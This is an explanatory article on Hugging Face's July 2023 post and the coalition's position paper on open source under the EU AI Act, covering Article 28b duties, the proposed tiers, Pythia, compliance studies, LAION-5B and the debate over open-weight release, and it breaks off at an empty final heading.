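# Hugging Face's July 2023 Post on Open Machine Learning and the EU AI Act

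## The post, its signatories and the draft law they were answering

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The first draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI. By 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, legislators had turned to the large models behind those uses. This raised the question, mostly left unaddressed in the first draft, of whether a group that publishes a model for anyone to download for free should have the same legal duties as a company that sells access to one.

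Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗*, a blog post from July 2023, is under 500 words long. It describes the company's experience with open development in two paragraphs, makes five recommendations, and links to a more important document, the 16-page position paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Hugging Face signed the paper with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, LAION and Open Future. In its announcement, dated 26 July 2023, Open Future gave the European Parliament's new rules for "foundation models" as the reason for the paper.

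The post repeats the paper's five recommendations almost word for word: define AI components, keep collaborative open source development outside the Act, support a new AI Office, allow limited real-world testing, and scale the duties on foundation models. It leaves out the reasons for them. It also leaves out the coalition's concession in the paper that openness alone does not ensure good outcomes, and that some duties should bind every foundation model on the EU market, including open ones.

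### The six signatories

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish and download models, datasets and demos, and it sells services to companies on top of that. It hosted over 250,000 models in mid-2023. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). As of 4 December, the deal still needed regulatory clearance, and Nvidia planned to close it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

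GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts code in roughly the way Hugging Face hosts models, and in 2023 it held nearly 1.8 million machine learning repositories (project folders). It was also the group's most experienced lobbyist. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* dates the company's work on the Act to 2021 and mentions a speech by its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, urging policymakers in Brussels to exempt developers.

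EleutherAI is a nonprofit lab that began as a volunteer group and has trained and released over two dozen language models, largely on donated computing time, so any duty on developers of foundation models would apply to it directly. LAION, also a nonprofit, builds large public datasets and trains models on them; the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used its LAION-5B collection. Creative Commons writes the standard licences for sharing creative work and has a general interest in open licensing. Open Future is a European policy group that does not host or train models, but its director, Paul Keller, had published the outline of the coalition's main proposal two months earlier.

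The coalition was not neutral and did not pretend to be. The paper describes its signatories as commercial and nonprofit "stakeholders" in open source AI. Their interests differed. EleutherAI and LAION feared paperwork they could not afford. Hugging Face and GitHub shared that worry indirectly, because a hosting business suffers when its users stop uploading.

### Models, weights and licences

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its developers choose an architecture, which is an arrangement of calculations, and training on data then sets the numbers inside those calculations, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and software to run them has a working copy of the model. Publishing a model means releasing its weights, whereas a company that sells access over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines and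 customers only send requests.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive. Fine-tuning, which means taking a model someone else has trained and training it a little further for a particular task or language, is much cheaper. Other people have fine-tuned EleutherAI's models to work in Spanish and German. Most of the open ecosystem works like this, with many developers adapting one original model, and the original developer often has no idea who they are.

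Source code is usually enough to explain what ordinary software does, but a model's behaviour also depends on its training data and training method, which are not visible in the finished model. Developers therefore publish a model card, a document describing how they built the model, what they trained it on, how it scored on tests, and which uses they did and did not intend.

An open licence permits anyone to use, study, change and share a piece of work. The meaning is well settled for software but was not for AI, as the position paper acknowledges. One of the examples it showcases is BLOOM, a multilingual language model from BigScience, a year-long project of more than 1,200 researchers on a French public supercomputer. BigScience released BLOOM under a "Responsible AI License" that forbids certain harmful uses, whereas the traditional definition of open source allows no restrictions on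 use. It is therefore unclear whether BLOOM would have counted as open source under the draft Act.

### Three drafts on the table

An EU regulation like the AI Act needs the agreement of the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Each takes a position on the Commission's proposal, and the three institutions then settle their differences in closed negotiations called the trilogue. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission made its proposal on 21 April 2021, the Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, the day of the first trilogue meeting. A second meeting took place on 18 July. The position paper came out eight days later, early enough to influence the negotiations.

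The Commission's 2021 proposal attached most duties to "high-risk" systems, a category it defined by what people use a system for. The coalition liked this version. Under it, a model sitting in a public repository had no duties until somebody built it into a high-risk system. (The paper describes the proposal as covering only high-risk systems, which is a simplification. It also banned a few practices outright and required disclosure for some others, such as deepfakes.)

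The Council's 2022 position extended the law further up the supply chain, to "general purpose AI systems". It covered them even when they were placed on the market only as pre-trained models that still needed fine-tuning, and it expressly included open source software. Many of the high-risk requirements would then have applied to them. The Council did exempt systems built solely for scientific research, along with all research and development activity on AI. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), Keller's analysis of the Parliament's committee text in May, notes that neither the Commission nor the Council had any provision on open source development. This is right in that neither offered an exemption, although the Council's text did mention open source software in order to include it.

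The Parliament adopted its text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, reports that members added exemptions for research and for open source AI components, but does not mention that the open source exemption excludes foundation models.

### What the Parliament's text contained

An EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its purpose, followed by legally binding articles. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but recitals cannot override them. Much of the open source dispute stems from this distinction, because the Parliament put the language most favorable to open source in the recitals.

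According to Recital 12a of the official text from the European Parliament (2024), open source software adds €65 to €95 billion to the EU's GDP. The recital would exempt free and open source AI components from the Act unless a provider supplies them as part of a high-risk system, a banned practice or a system with disclosure duties.

Under Recital 12b, neither developing open source components collaboratively nor putting them on an open repository should count as "placing on the market" or "putting into service", the two events that trigger most duties in the Act. The recital lists signs that an activity may still be commercial: charging a price (except between very small firms), charging for technical support, using personal data for purposes beyond security and compatibility, and "providing a software platform through which the provider monetises other services". The last is a fair description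 of Hugging Face, and on a plain reading, models that the company itself developed and hosted could have counted as commercial even if they were free. The position paper praises the three recitals but does not mention this point. It also places the commercial test in Recital 12a, where it does not appear in the adopted text.

Recital 12c would exempt developers of open components from supply-chain duties and encourage them to publish model cards and data cards instead.

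Article 2(5d) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Open Future explains that this exclusion responded to civil society groups' worry that companies would run pilot projects on the public and call them research. But it made it unclear whether the exemption covered the common practice of posting experimental models online for anyone to try. Hugging Face alone hosted about 50,000 such demos. The article is also narrower than the Parliament's own Recital 2f, which calls for excluding systems built solely for scientific research.

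Article 2(5e) turns Recital 12a into binding law, then adds a sentence: the exemption "shall not apply to foundation models". The Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. By the coalition's count, several hundred openly available models already fitted that definition. (The final Act dropped the term in favour of "general-purpose AI model".)

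What those models would have faced is in Article 28b. Paragraph 1 requires a provider to meet the article's conditions before making a foundation model available on the market or putting it into service. It applies whether the model stands alone, sits inside a product, reaches users as an online service or comes "under free and open source licences". Two law firms' guides, Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* and CMS's *AI Act*, go through the duties that follow. Under paragraph 2 the provider must:

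- (a) identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with methods such as bringing in independent experts, and document the risks that remain;
- (b) use only datasets under suitable governance, which includes checking the sources and looking for bias;
- (c) design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and test it extensively;
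- (d) follow standards for saving energy and resources, once such standards exist, and build in the means to measure and log consumption;
- (e) write technical documentation and instructions that let other companies build on the model lawfully;
- (f) set up a quality management system, meaning a documented internal process for ensuring compliance;
- (g) register the model in an EU database.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Paragraph 4 adds duties for providers of the models behind generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video. These providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

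These duties are lighter than those for high-risk systems, and Sidley stresses that foundation models did not fall into the high-risk category by default. Careful open projects were already doing several of the things required, especially documentation. Compliance is difficult partly because the wording is vague. Open Future counted six uses of "appropriate" in Article 28b, and volunteer groups, unlike large companies, cannot pay lawyers to work out what is appropriate.

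### Whether uploading a model triggers the duties

Suppose the Parliament's text is in force in 2024, and a volunteer group trains a language model and uploads the weights to a public repository under an open licence. Does the group need a quality management system? Under Recital 12b, the upload is neither a placing on the market nor a putting into service. But the open source exemption in Article 2(5e) does not cover the model, because it is a foundation model, and Article 28b explicitly mentions open licences.

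Open Future called the text ambiguous, but one reading reconciles the provisions and gives each of them some effect. Article 28b applies only when a provider makes a model available on the market or puts it into service, and under Recital 12b a non-commercial upload does neither. Volunteers would therefore be exempt, and the reference to open licences would apply only to companies that supply open models as part of a business, for example by charging for support.

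The argument is decent, but there are substantial objections to it. The volunteers' protection is in a recital, while the provisions that expose them are in articles. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, made this point in its own proposed amendments, *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*. It added that the binding definition of "putting into service" covers any supply of a model to a deployer, the Act's word for whoever uses a system professionally. The definition doesn't require the supply to be commercial, so the volunteers might meet it if a business downloads their model and starts using it.

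Recital 12b also protects "AI components", a term the Parliament never defined. Recital 12a mentions models among the things people share under open licences, and the Parliament excluded foundation models from an exemption for components, which suggests it considered them components. Yet the text defines a foundation model as "an AI system model", which leaves it unclear whether a foundation model is a system or part of one.

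Recital 12c has the same weakness. It would free open developers from supply-chain duties, but Article 28(2) makes no exception for open source. When someone integrates a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, the article requires the model's provider to give the new provider documentation, technical access or other assistance.

A court might have sided with the volunteers, but they would have had to publish before finding out. The draft's maximum fines, for the most serious breaches, were €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Open Future thought the trilogue could still fix the text, and that the Parliament's draft already contained what was needed.

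## The coalition's case for duties that depend on use and scale

The coalition wanted to end this uncertainty by tying duties to what a developer does with a model. A volunteer group that publishes weights for others to study would have few or no duties, while a company that sells a service built on the same weights would have to meet every requirement in Article 28b. The coalition argued that open development lets outsiders find faults and helps small developers compete, and that EU software law already makes this distinction.

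### Scrutiny, competition and software law

Outsiders can examine a system much more closely when they have its components. The coalition's main example in the position paper is Lensa, an app that turned people's photos into glamorised portraits and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, and because LAION had published the training data, a reporter could search it and find pictures that made such images more likely. The example shows how openness helps people diagnose a problem, though in this case only after the app had reached the public. The coalition offers no evidence that open models end up less biased than closed ones. It claims that closed models have similar biases, which fewer people can investigate.

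The coalition bases its claim about competition on cost, arguing that volunteers can pool resources to train a large model and that many more people can afford to fine-tune one. Research institutes in Spain, France and Sweden had released models in their own languages while most commercial developers concentrated on English. Of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, the coalition found that nine belonged to individuals, nine to academic organisations and startups, and two to large technology companies. But these are code projects, which can depend on models trained by much richer organisations.

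As legal precedent, the coalition cites the 2019 Copyright Directive, which exempts open source platforms from having to filter uploads, and two laws still in draft in 2023. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products, and the Product Liability Directive governs who pays when a product causes harm. Both drafts exempted open source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Companies could help develop such software without taking on a manufacturer's duties, and whoever built it into a product had to make the product comply.

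These drafts were partly unfavorable to the coalition's members. GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022), an earlier position paper, quotes the Commission's recital on open source from the Cyber Resilience Act. That recital's list of signs of commercial activity is almost word for word the list in the Parliament's Recital 12b, including the clause about software platforms that seems to describe Hugging Face. The clause appears to have come from the body of law that the coalition presented as a model.

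The comparison with software is also limited because a model's weights do not reveal its training data. A company that builds a model into a product often depends on the original developer for that and other information. Putting every duty on the downstream company would therefore be hard, and the coalition accepts that developers of foundation models should document their models.

### Components, repositories, the AI Office and public demos

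Four of the five recommendations are fairly short, and the coalition mostly did not draft replacement wording for them.

The coalition asked legislators to define "AI component" but did not propose a definition. GitHub had been more specific in 2022, when it divided an AI system into six layers of software, from the tools that manage the hardware up to the interface, with the trained model as one layer. Because a model file does nothing without software to run it, GitHub suggested a recital stating that models "incapable of producing outputs directly" are not AI systems. This recital would not have helped much by mid-2023, because the Parliament had by then written duties for models themselves.

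The recommendation on repositories would make explicit that people can develop open source components together and post them publicly without becoming subject to the Act. Uploading a model would also not trigger the Article 28 duty to assist whoever later builds it into a high-risk system. In *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act*, Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), then at Hugging Face, gives the example of an open model that ends up in a system running a power station. He thought it "not very clear" whether the original developer would have to give the operator information. Hosting companies also wanted clarity because the Act places duties on distributors, and a company can be a distributor even if it charges nothing. GitHub had compared its role to that of a logistics company, which carries components between businesses without selling them.

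The coalition also supported the Parliament's plan to turn the AI Board of the earlier drafts into a stronger AI Office, which would coordinate national regulators. It wanted open source developers to be represented there, partly through an advisory forum, and it mentioned "modest amendments" without listing them. This is the least controversial of the five recommendations, but the proposal on foundation models depends on it because the AI Office would decide which models face the heavier duties.

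The coalition asked for a research exemption that permits limited testing in real-world conditions, so that developers could keep posting public demos. Unlike a model card, which contains fixed information, a demo lets someone with no programming skills try a model in their own language or for their own purpose and see where it fails. Demos also make it easier for many people to red-team a model, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The coalition recognised that the Parliament was trying to close a loophole, but it did not suggest a limit on the number of users, the length of a test or the kind of use. Without such limits, the proposal would have done little to reassure a legislator worried about companies running pilot projects on the public.

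A narrower argument was available, because the exclusion probably did not cover all research demos. The European Parliament defined testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, and many research demos have no particular intended purpose.

### Four obstacles in Article 28b

Peter Cihon, a policy manager at GitHub, told VentureBeat that policymakers had concentrated on "the API model", in which a company sells access over the internet. Such a company has a finished product and a legal department. The coalition describes open foundation models as research artefacts that other people adapt before using. It argues that four duties would be impractical for the groups that make these models.

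The biggest burden is the quality management system in Article 28b(2f). The coalition argues that this normally requires a final product, which determines the acceptable standards, and staff who know both the law and the technology. A typical volunteer project has neither. Muñoz Ferrandis likewise singles out quality management as potentially expensive for research labs and small firms, but calls documentation "much needed". The coalition doesn't mention that the Parliament's text allowed providers to experiment with how they met this requirement. That would have softened the duty, but volunteers would still have had to guess which experiments a regulator would accept.

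The objection to independent auditors is weaker. Article 28b(2a) mentions independent experts, not auditors, and only as an example of an appropriate method for dealing with risks. The coalition worries that a regulator "could" interpret this as requiring paid specialists, which is possible because the article is vague. It adds that outside experts can already examine open models more easily than closed ones. Yet it keeps paragraph 2a unchanged among the duties that should apply to every foundation model. If the clause would force volunteers to hire auditors, the coalition's own proposal would too. Perhaps it expected the negotiators to soften the clause, but it did not ask them to.

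The energy logging requirement in Article 28b(2d) is a problem for groups that train models on other people's computers. Only the owner of a cluster can measure its energy consumption accurately, and EleutherAI reports that cloud providers consider some of this information proprietary. EleutherAI describes the draft as requiring developers to report the cluster's energy use, but the article requires only that they build in the means to measure and log consumption. Even this weaker duty suits open models badly, because a file of weights cannot log anything and the developer does not control the software or machines on which other people run it.

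The last obstacle is the ten-year record-keeping duty in Article 28b(3). Open projects are often ad hoc, and EleutherAI itself operated for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. A public repository could probably store the documents, but somebody still has to be responsible for them. The same difficulty affects the risk assessment, which the coalition wanted to keep, because nobody can say who owes it without knowing who the provider is.

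### Baseline and additional duties

All six members of the coalition had asked for more in April. In Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), a letter to four members of the Parliament, they joined Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe in asking to remove the sentence that excluded general-purpose models from the open source exemption. Without that sentence, open models would have faced duties only in commercial use, in high-risk systems, or in the other uses the Act singled out. The Parliament kept the exclusion.

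On 11 May, Paul Keller proposed a compromise in Open Future's analysis of the committee text. He thought it important that the rules for foundation models cover open ones, but with fewer duties. Every foundation model would carry baseline duties, and those that developers deploy at scale or offer commercially would carry more. The July position paper adopts this idea. Open Future stressed in its announcement that the paper "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for open foundation models. Creative Commons acknowledged that open source AI can make harmful uses accessible to more people.

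The baseline consists of the Article 28b duties on risk assessment (2a), data governance (2b), technical documentation (2e) and generative AI (4). The additional duties are the remaining ones, on performance and safety testing (2c), energy (2d), quality management (2f), registration (2g) and keeping records for ten years (3).

This division does not quite match the coalition's complaints. The coalition never explains why paragraph 2c, which contains the main requirement to test a model for safety and cybersecurity, would be impractical. The baseline also includes paragraph 4b, which requires developers to train generative models with adequate safeguards against illegal content. That could be harder for a volunteer group than some of the duties it would be exempt from, especially if the group wants to study what a model learns from its data before anyone corrects the model.

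It is also unclear which models would face the additional duties. One passage reserves them for models that are "commercially deployed or reach a particular threshold meriting additional scrutiny". A later passage applies them to models made available on the market, and to models put into service only if they exceed the threshold. Open Future's summary mentions only commercial supply.

The difference matters most for a very capable model that a non-commercial group uploads for free. Under the passage quoted above, meeting the threshold might be enough for the duties to apply. Under the more detailed wording, they would not apply, provided that uploading does not count as putting into service. In Open Future's summary, the model's size is irrelevant. The proposal does not settle this case, which would matter most to people worried about dangerous open models. The coalition also left the AI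 Office to decide whether the threshold should measure computing power, ability or number of users. Muñoz Ferrandis warned against making a model's "power" the main test and wanted more tangible measures, but did not name any.

The baseline similarly leaves out models that are only uploaded to a repository. It applies to models that someone puts into service or makes available on the market, and under the coalition's recommendation on repositories, uploading counts as neither. The table combines that recommendation with the more detailed wording of the tiers.

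| How the model reaches people | Baseline duties | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial upload only, any size | No | No |
| Non-commercial service, below the threshold | Yes | No |
| Non-commercial service, above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial supply, any size | Yes | Yes |

On this reading, very few developers would be subject to the baseline alone, such as a university that runs a modest model as a free public service. The volunteers on whose behalf the coalition objected to Article 28b would have no duties as long as they only uploaded weights. The coalition was not seeking a full exemption, but its proposal would have come close to giving these volunteers one. It could have avoided this by proposing that the baseline apply on publication.

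Small companies, by contrast, would get no relief. A two-person startup that sells access to a fine-tuned model is supplying it commercially, so it could owe every duty in the article. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that open development helps small firms compete. Three months later, Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), written with the copyright campaign group Communia, asked for lighter transparency duties for small and medium-sized businesses and for non-commercial and open source developers.

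### Pythia under the two schemes

EleutherAI's strongest example was its own research. For *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues used computing power from Stability AI to train language models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on a large collection of English text and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed, making 16 models. For each model they saved 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights: one before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

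The checkpoints let researchers see when a model learns something, which they couldn't determine from the finished model alone. Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy began to correlate with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data only after about 65,000 steps, nearly halfway through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

If every checkpoint counts as a separate model, 16 models with 154 checkpoints each become 2,464 models. The April letter had used this figure to warn of "nearly 2500 registrations in the EU database". In July, EleutherAI put the total at over 5,000, including variations that it did not itemise, and said that each would need its own documentation, testing and reporting. It concluded that it could not do such a project again under the Parliament's text. It also promised to comply with the final law as best it could and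 to publish its compliance costs.

This is a worst case because it assumes that uploading the models triggers Article 28b, which was uncertain, and that every checkpoint meets the definition of a foundation model, which is unlikely. The checkpoint from before training has not learned from any data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training of the smaller models and found that they start to give non-random answers only around step 1,000. If the larger models behave similarly, the first 11 checkpoints of each model, 176 in all, can hardly count as adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which still leaves 2,288. A regulator might sensibly have accepted one set of documents for the whole suite, since the models share an architecture and come from nearly the same data, but Article 28b did not guarantee this. *PolyPythias* also released about 7,000 more checkpoints.

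The coalition's tiers would have spared EleutherAI the registrations, quality management, energy logging and the ten-year rule. But risk assessment and documentation belong to the baseline, so if the baseline applied and each checkpoint counted separately, EleutherAI would still have had to produce 2,464 risk assessments and as many sets of documentation. The tiers reduce the work for each model without reducing the number of models. The coalition's recommendation on repositories would have solved this for Pythia, because EleutherAI's uploads would have created no duties. The coalition did not ask for a rule that counts all the checkpoints from one training run as a single model, which would have dealt with the multiplication directly.

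The European Commission adopted something close to that rule two years later in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the guidelines treat a provider's further development of a training run as part of the same model. The question rarely arises for smaller models, because the guidelines define a general-purpose model as one trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). With about 300 billion tokens, the largest Pythia model took roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, and all 16 together took about 9 × 10^22, still below the threshold.

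## Opposing views and the evidence on open release

The coalition's two tiers were a compromise that critics on both sides opposed. Some wanted every developer of a general-purpose model to have duties, however they released it. Others wanted the law to exempt open source developers and bind only those who deployed a model.

### The case for equal duties

The stricter view had wide support in the spring of 2023. In April, Gebru, Hanna and colleagues argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023) that developers of general-purpose models should be accountable for them from data collection onwards. Over 50 people and organisations signed it, according to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that helped lead the work.

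They mainly argue that some harms start in the model itself. Language models have reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data, and a company that builds a product on such a model inherits the problem. The company usually cannot fix it, because it did not choose the training data and often cannot see that data.

Gebru and colleagues also warned in the brief that the Council's text would let large companies profit from a model while smaller firms downstream took the blame. Under that text, developers of general-purpose AI could escape their duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse. An open source exemption could have a similar effect if a large company published its weights, left compliance to whoever used them, and made its money elsewhere.

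The brief does not apply this argument to open source. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) points out that the brief does not discuss open source separately, so equal treatment for open models is an inference from its demand for duties throughout a model's life. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy director, signed the brief, and Hugging Face signed the coalition's paper three months later. The two documents are partly compatible, since the coalition also wanted risk assessment and documentation from developers.

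The argument about access is weakest against the coalition's own nonprofits. Anyone can inspect the data behind EleutherAI's models, including companies that build on them. The argument is much stronger against developers who publish weights but keep the data secret. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open models are released this way.

Since 2023 the main argument against open release, which the brief did not make, has been that nobody can take back published weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe what a developer gives up by publishing them. A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse and fix a fault for everyone at once. After it publishes the weights, it cannot see who uses the model or trace misuse to a source, and a fix reaches only the people who install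 it. Anyone with the skill and computing power can fine-tune the safeguards away and share the altered copy. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, produced the framework jointly. Z.AI publishes open models itself, so it has no obvious interest in exaggerating these problems.

Tse and colleagues want stricter thresholds for releasing open models than closed ones. But they confine their framework to models near the frontier of capability and want to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. Özcan and colleagues also oppose a single rule for all open models. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Özcan and colleagues had not seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by then, but they warned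 against waiting for it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar position in July 2026. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) proposes that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing". Amodei welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He therefore supports treating open and closed models equally at the top of the capability range, but not imposing the same duties on every foundation model.

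Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that such companies stand to gain from more scrutiny of open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest firms. These concerns are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't address the point about recall, which Z.AI also makes.

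The point about recall makes it harder to defend the coalition's position that non-commercial uploads should carry no duties, especially as open models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model could soon appear in one that anyone can download.

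### The case for regulating only use

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made the opposite case in August 2022, when the Council was working on its text. Open Future's *Brookings warns about chilling effects on Open Source AI development* (2022) quotes him in favour of "exempting open-source AI until it is used for a high-risk application". He expected the Council's approach to endanger open source contributors, "likely without improving use of GPAI". (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI.)

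Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, gave a fuller version of the reasoning in 2024. He was writing about a California bill on large models, but his argument applies more generally. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Howard compares models to web browsers, calculators and word processors, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will use them for harm. If the law makes developers liable anyway, he argues, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" can create such tools. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) concludes that "the focus should be on regulating their applications", especially in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

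Howard also separates releasing a model's weights from deploying the model in a product or service. Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argues that most big companies only deploy, so a law aimed at release would not affect them but would apply to their open competitors. This is less true now, since OpenAI published open-weight models in 2025, but it is still a good reason to check whether a duty applies to release, deployment or both, as Article 28b did.

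The obvious objection is that a duty on deployers would not stop a criminal deployer. Howard answers in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that determined groups could train their own models or steal them, so restrictions would leave powerful AI with the richest and least scrupulous. This is plausible for a state, though much less convincing for a small group that could download and adapt a model but never afford to train one.

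A related dispute is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes a July 2026 letter organised by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia. The signatories warn that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many people can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it. Amodei doubts that defenders would have the advantage in biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while a defence takes years. The answer probably differs by field, and neither document includes measurements.

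Enforcement is difficult for both camps. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, notes that Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but people could still download DeepSeek's model weights from Hugging Face. CEPS wants to place duties on hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub, nearly the opposite of what the coalition asked for. Hosts can take files down, but CEPS acknowledges that copies also spread through mirrors and file-sharing networks.

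### What open developers disclosed in 2023

The case for a wider exemption would be much stronger if openness already achieved what regulators wanted. The day after the Parliament's vote, Stanford University researchers published an early test of this, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in the draft and assessed the 12 they could judge from public information. They scored the flagship models of ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. The two lead researchers scored everything separately before the group settled the differences, and their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

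BLOOM, from BigScience and Hugging Face, came first with 36 points out of 48 and was the only model to reach 75%. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX scored 29. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic, whose models were closed or restricted, scored under 25%.

EleutherAI received 19 of the 20 points for disclosing its data and computing resources, but only 10 of the 28 points for describing, testing and deploying its model. Google's closed PaLM 2 received 11 of the 12 points for deployment, since a company that provides access to its own model can monitor and influence its use much more easily than one that releases its model openly.

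The method also somewhat favoured openness, because Bommasani and colleagues could score only public information. A company that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing got no credit for the testing. The study is therefore better evidence about transparency than about safety. Still, none of the ten providers, open or closed, explained which risks it had left unmitigated and why, though the draft required this. In 2023, open release made public much of what a disclosure rule would have required, but it was a poor substitute for requiring developers to test their models.

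### Whether volunteers could have complied

Bommasani and colleagues judged the 12 requirements feasible. Taking the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42 out of 48, so one or the other had already done most of what each requirement involved. But both had far more resources than a small volunteer group, so the total doesn't show that such a group could do all of it at once.

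A footnote adds that the 12 requirements leave out "a few of the most substantive" ones, which outsiders could not meaningfully assess. The researchers say that their scores therefore understate the difficulty of complying with all 22. The 12 cover data, computing, the model and its deployment, but not a quality management system, which the coalition considered its biggest obstacle, so the study cannot settle that complaint.

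The study does weaken the complaint about energy. EleutherAI lost only one point in total across five requirements, including energy use, so it must have scored at least 3 out of 4 on energy, although it largely relied on other people's computers. Apparently a developer can report the energy used in training without owning the cluster, at least if the owner cooperates. However, the study scored published information, not whether developers had built in the means to log consumption.

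*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish models and code with their papers may face duties that they lack the time, budget and expertise to meet. Castro, in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*, sees no reason to favour or penalise a company because its model is open, but thinks that complex rules are particularly hard on projects run by individuals with no company behind them. He also warns that a research exemption can become a loophole if businesses later reuse the exempt models.

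Neither the coalition nor the Stanford researchers estimate the cost of compliance. Bommasani and colleagues call much of the work "minimal" compared with building a model. That is reasonable for documentation, but the argument is weaker for volunteers who train models on donated computing time and have no comparable budget.

### LAION-5B and the limits of outside scrutiny

Outside scrutiny of LAION-5B helped explain the Lensa app's sexualised portraits, but the position paper does not report that anyone then corrected the dataset or the model.

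In December 2023, five months after the paper, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported a much worse fault in LAION-5B. He had found 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse material, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The dataset contained captions and links rather than the pictures themselves, but anyone who trained a model on it had to download the pictures. Thiel could not legally browse for such images, so he narrowed the search using LAION's own ratings of how likely each picture was to be unsafe, then had the candidates compared with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images.

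LAION withdrew the dataset that month. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with help from child protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation.

Public access led to a correction in this case, and the coalition can fairly say that no outsider could have checked a secret dataset in the same way. But LAION-5B had been public since March 2022, so the discovery took about 21 months and the cleaned version another eight. The search also required specialists and restricted databases, so a reporter or volunteer could not have done it. The correction did not change copies of the old dataset that people had already downloaded, or models already trained on it, such as versions of Stable Diffusion.

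LAION could have run similar checks before publishing, since the fingerprint databases already existed. This supports a duty to check data in advance, which the coalition accepted in principle by keeping Article 28b(2b) in its baseline. But the article applied to model providers, not dataset publishers.

### Documentation of open-weight models in 2026

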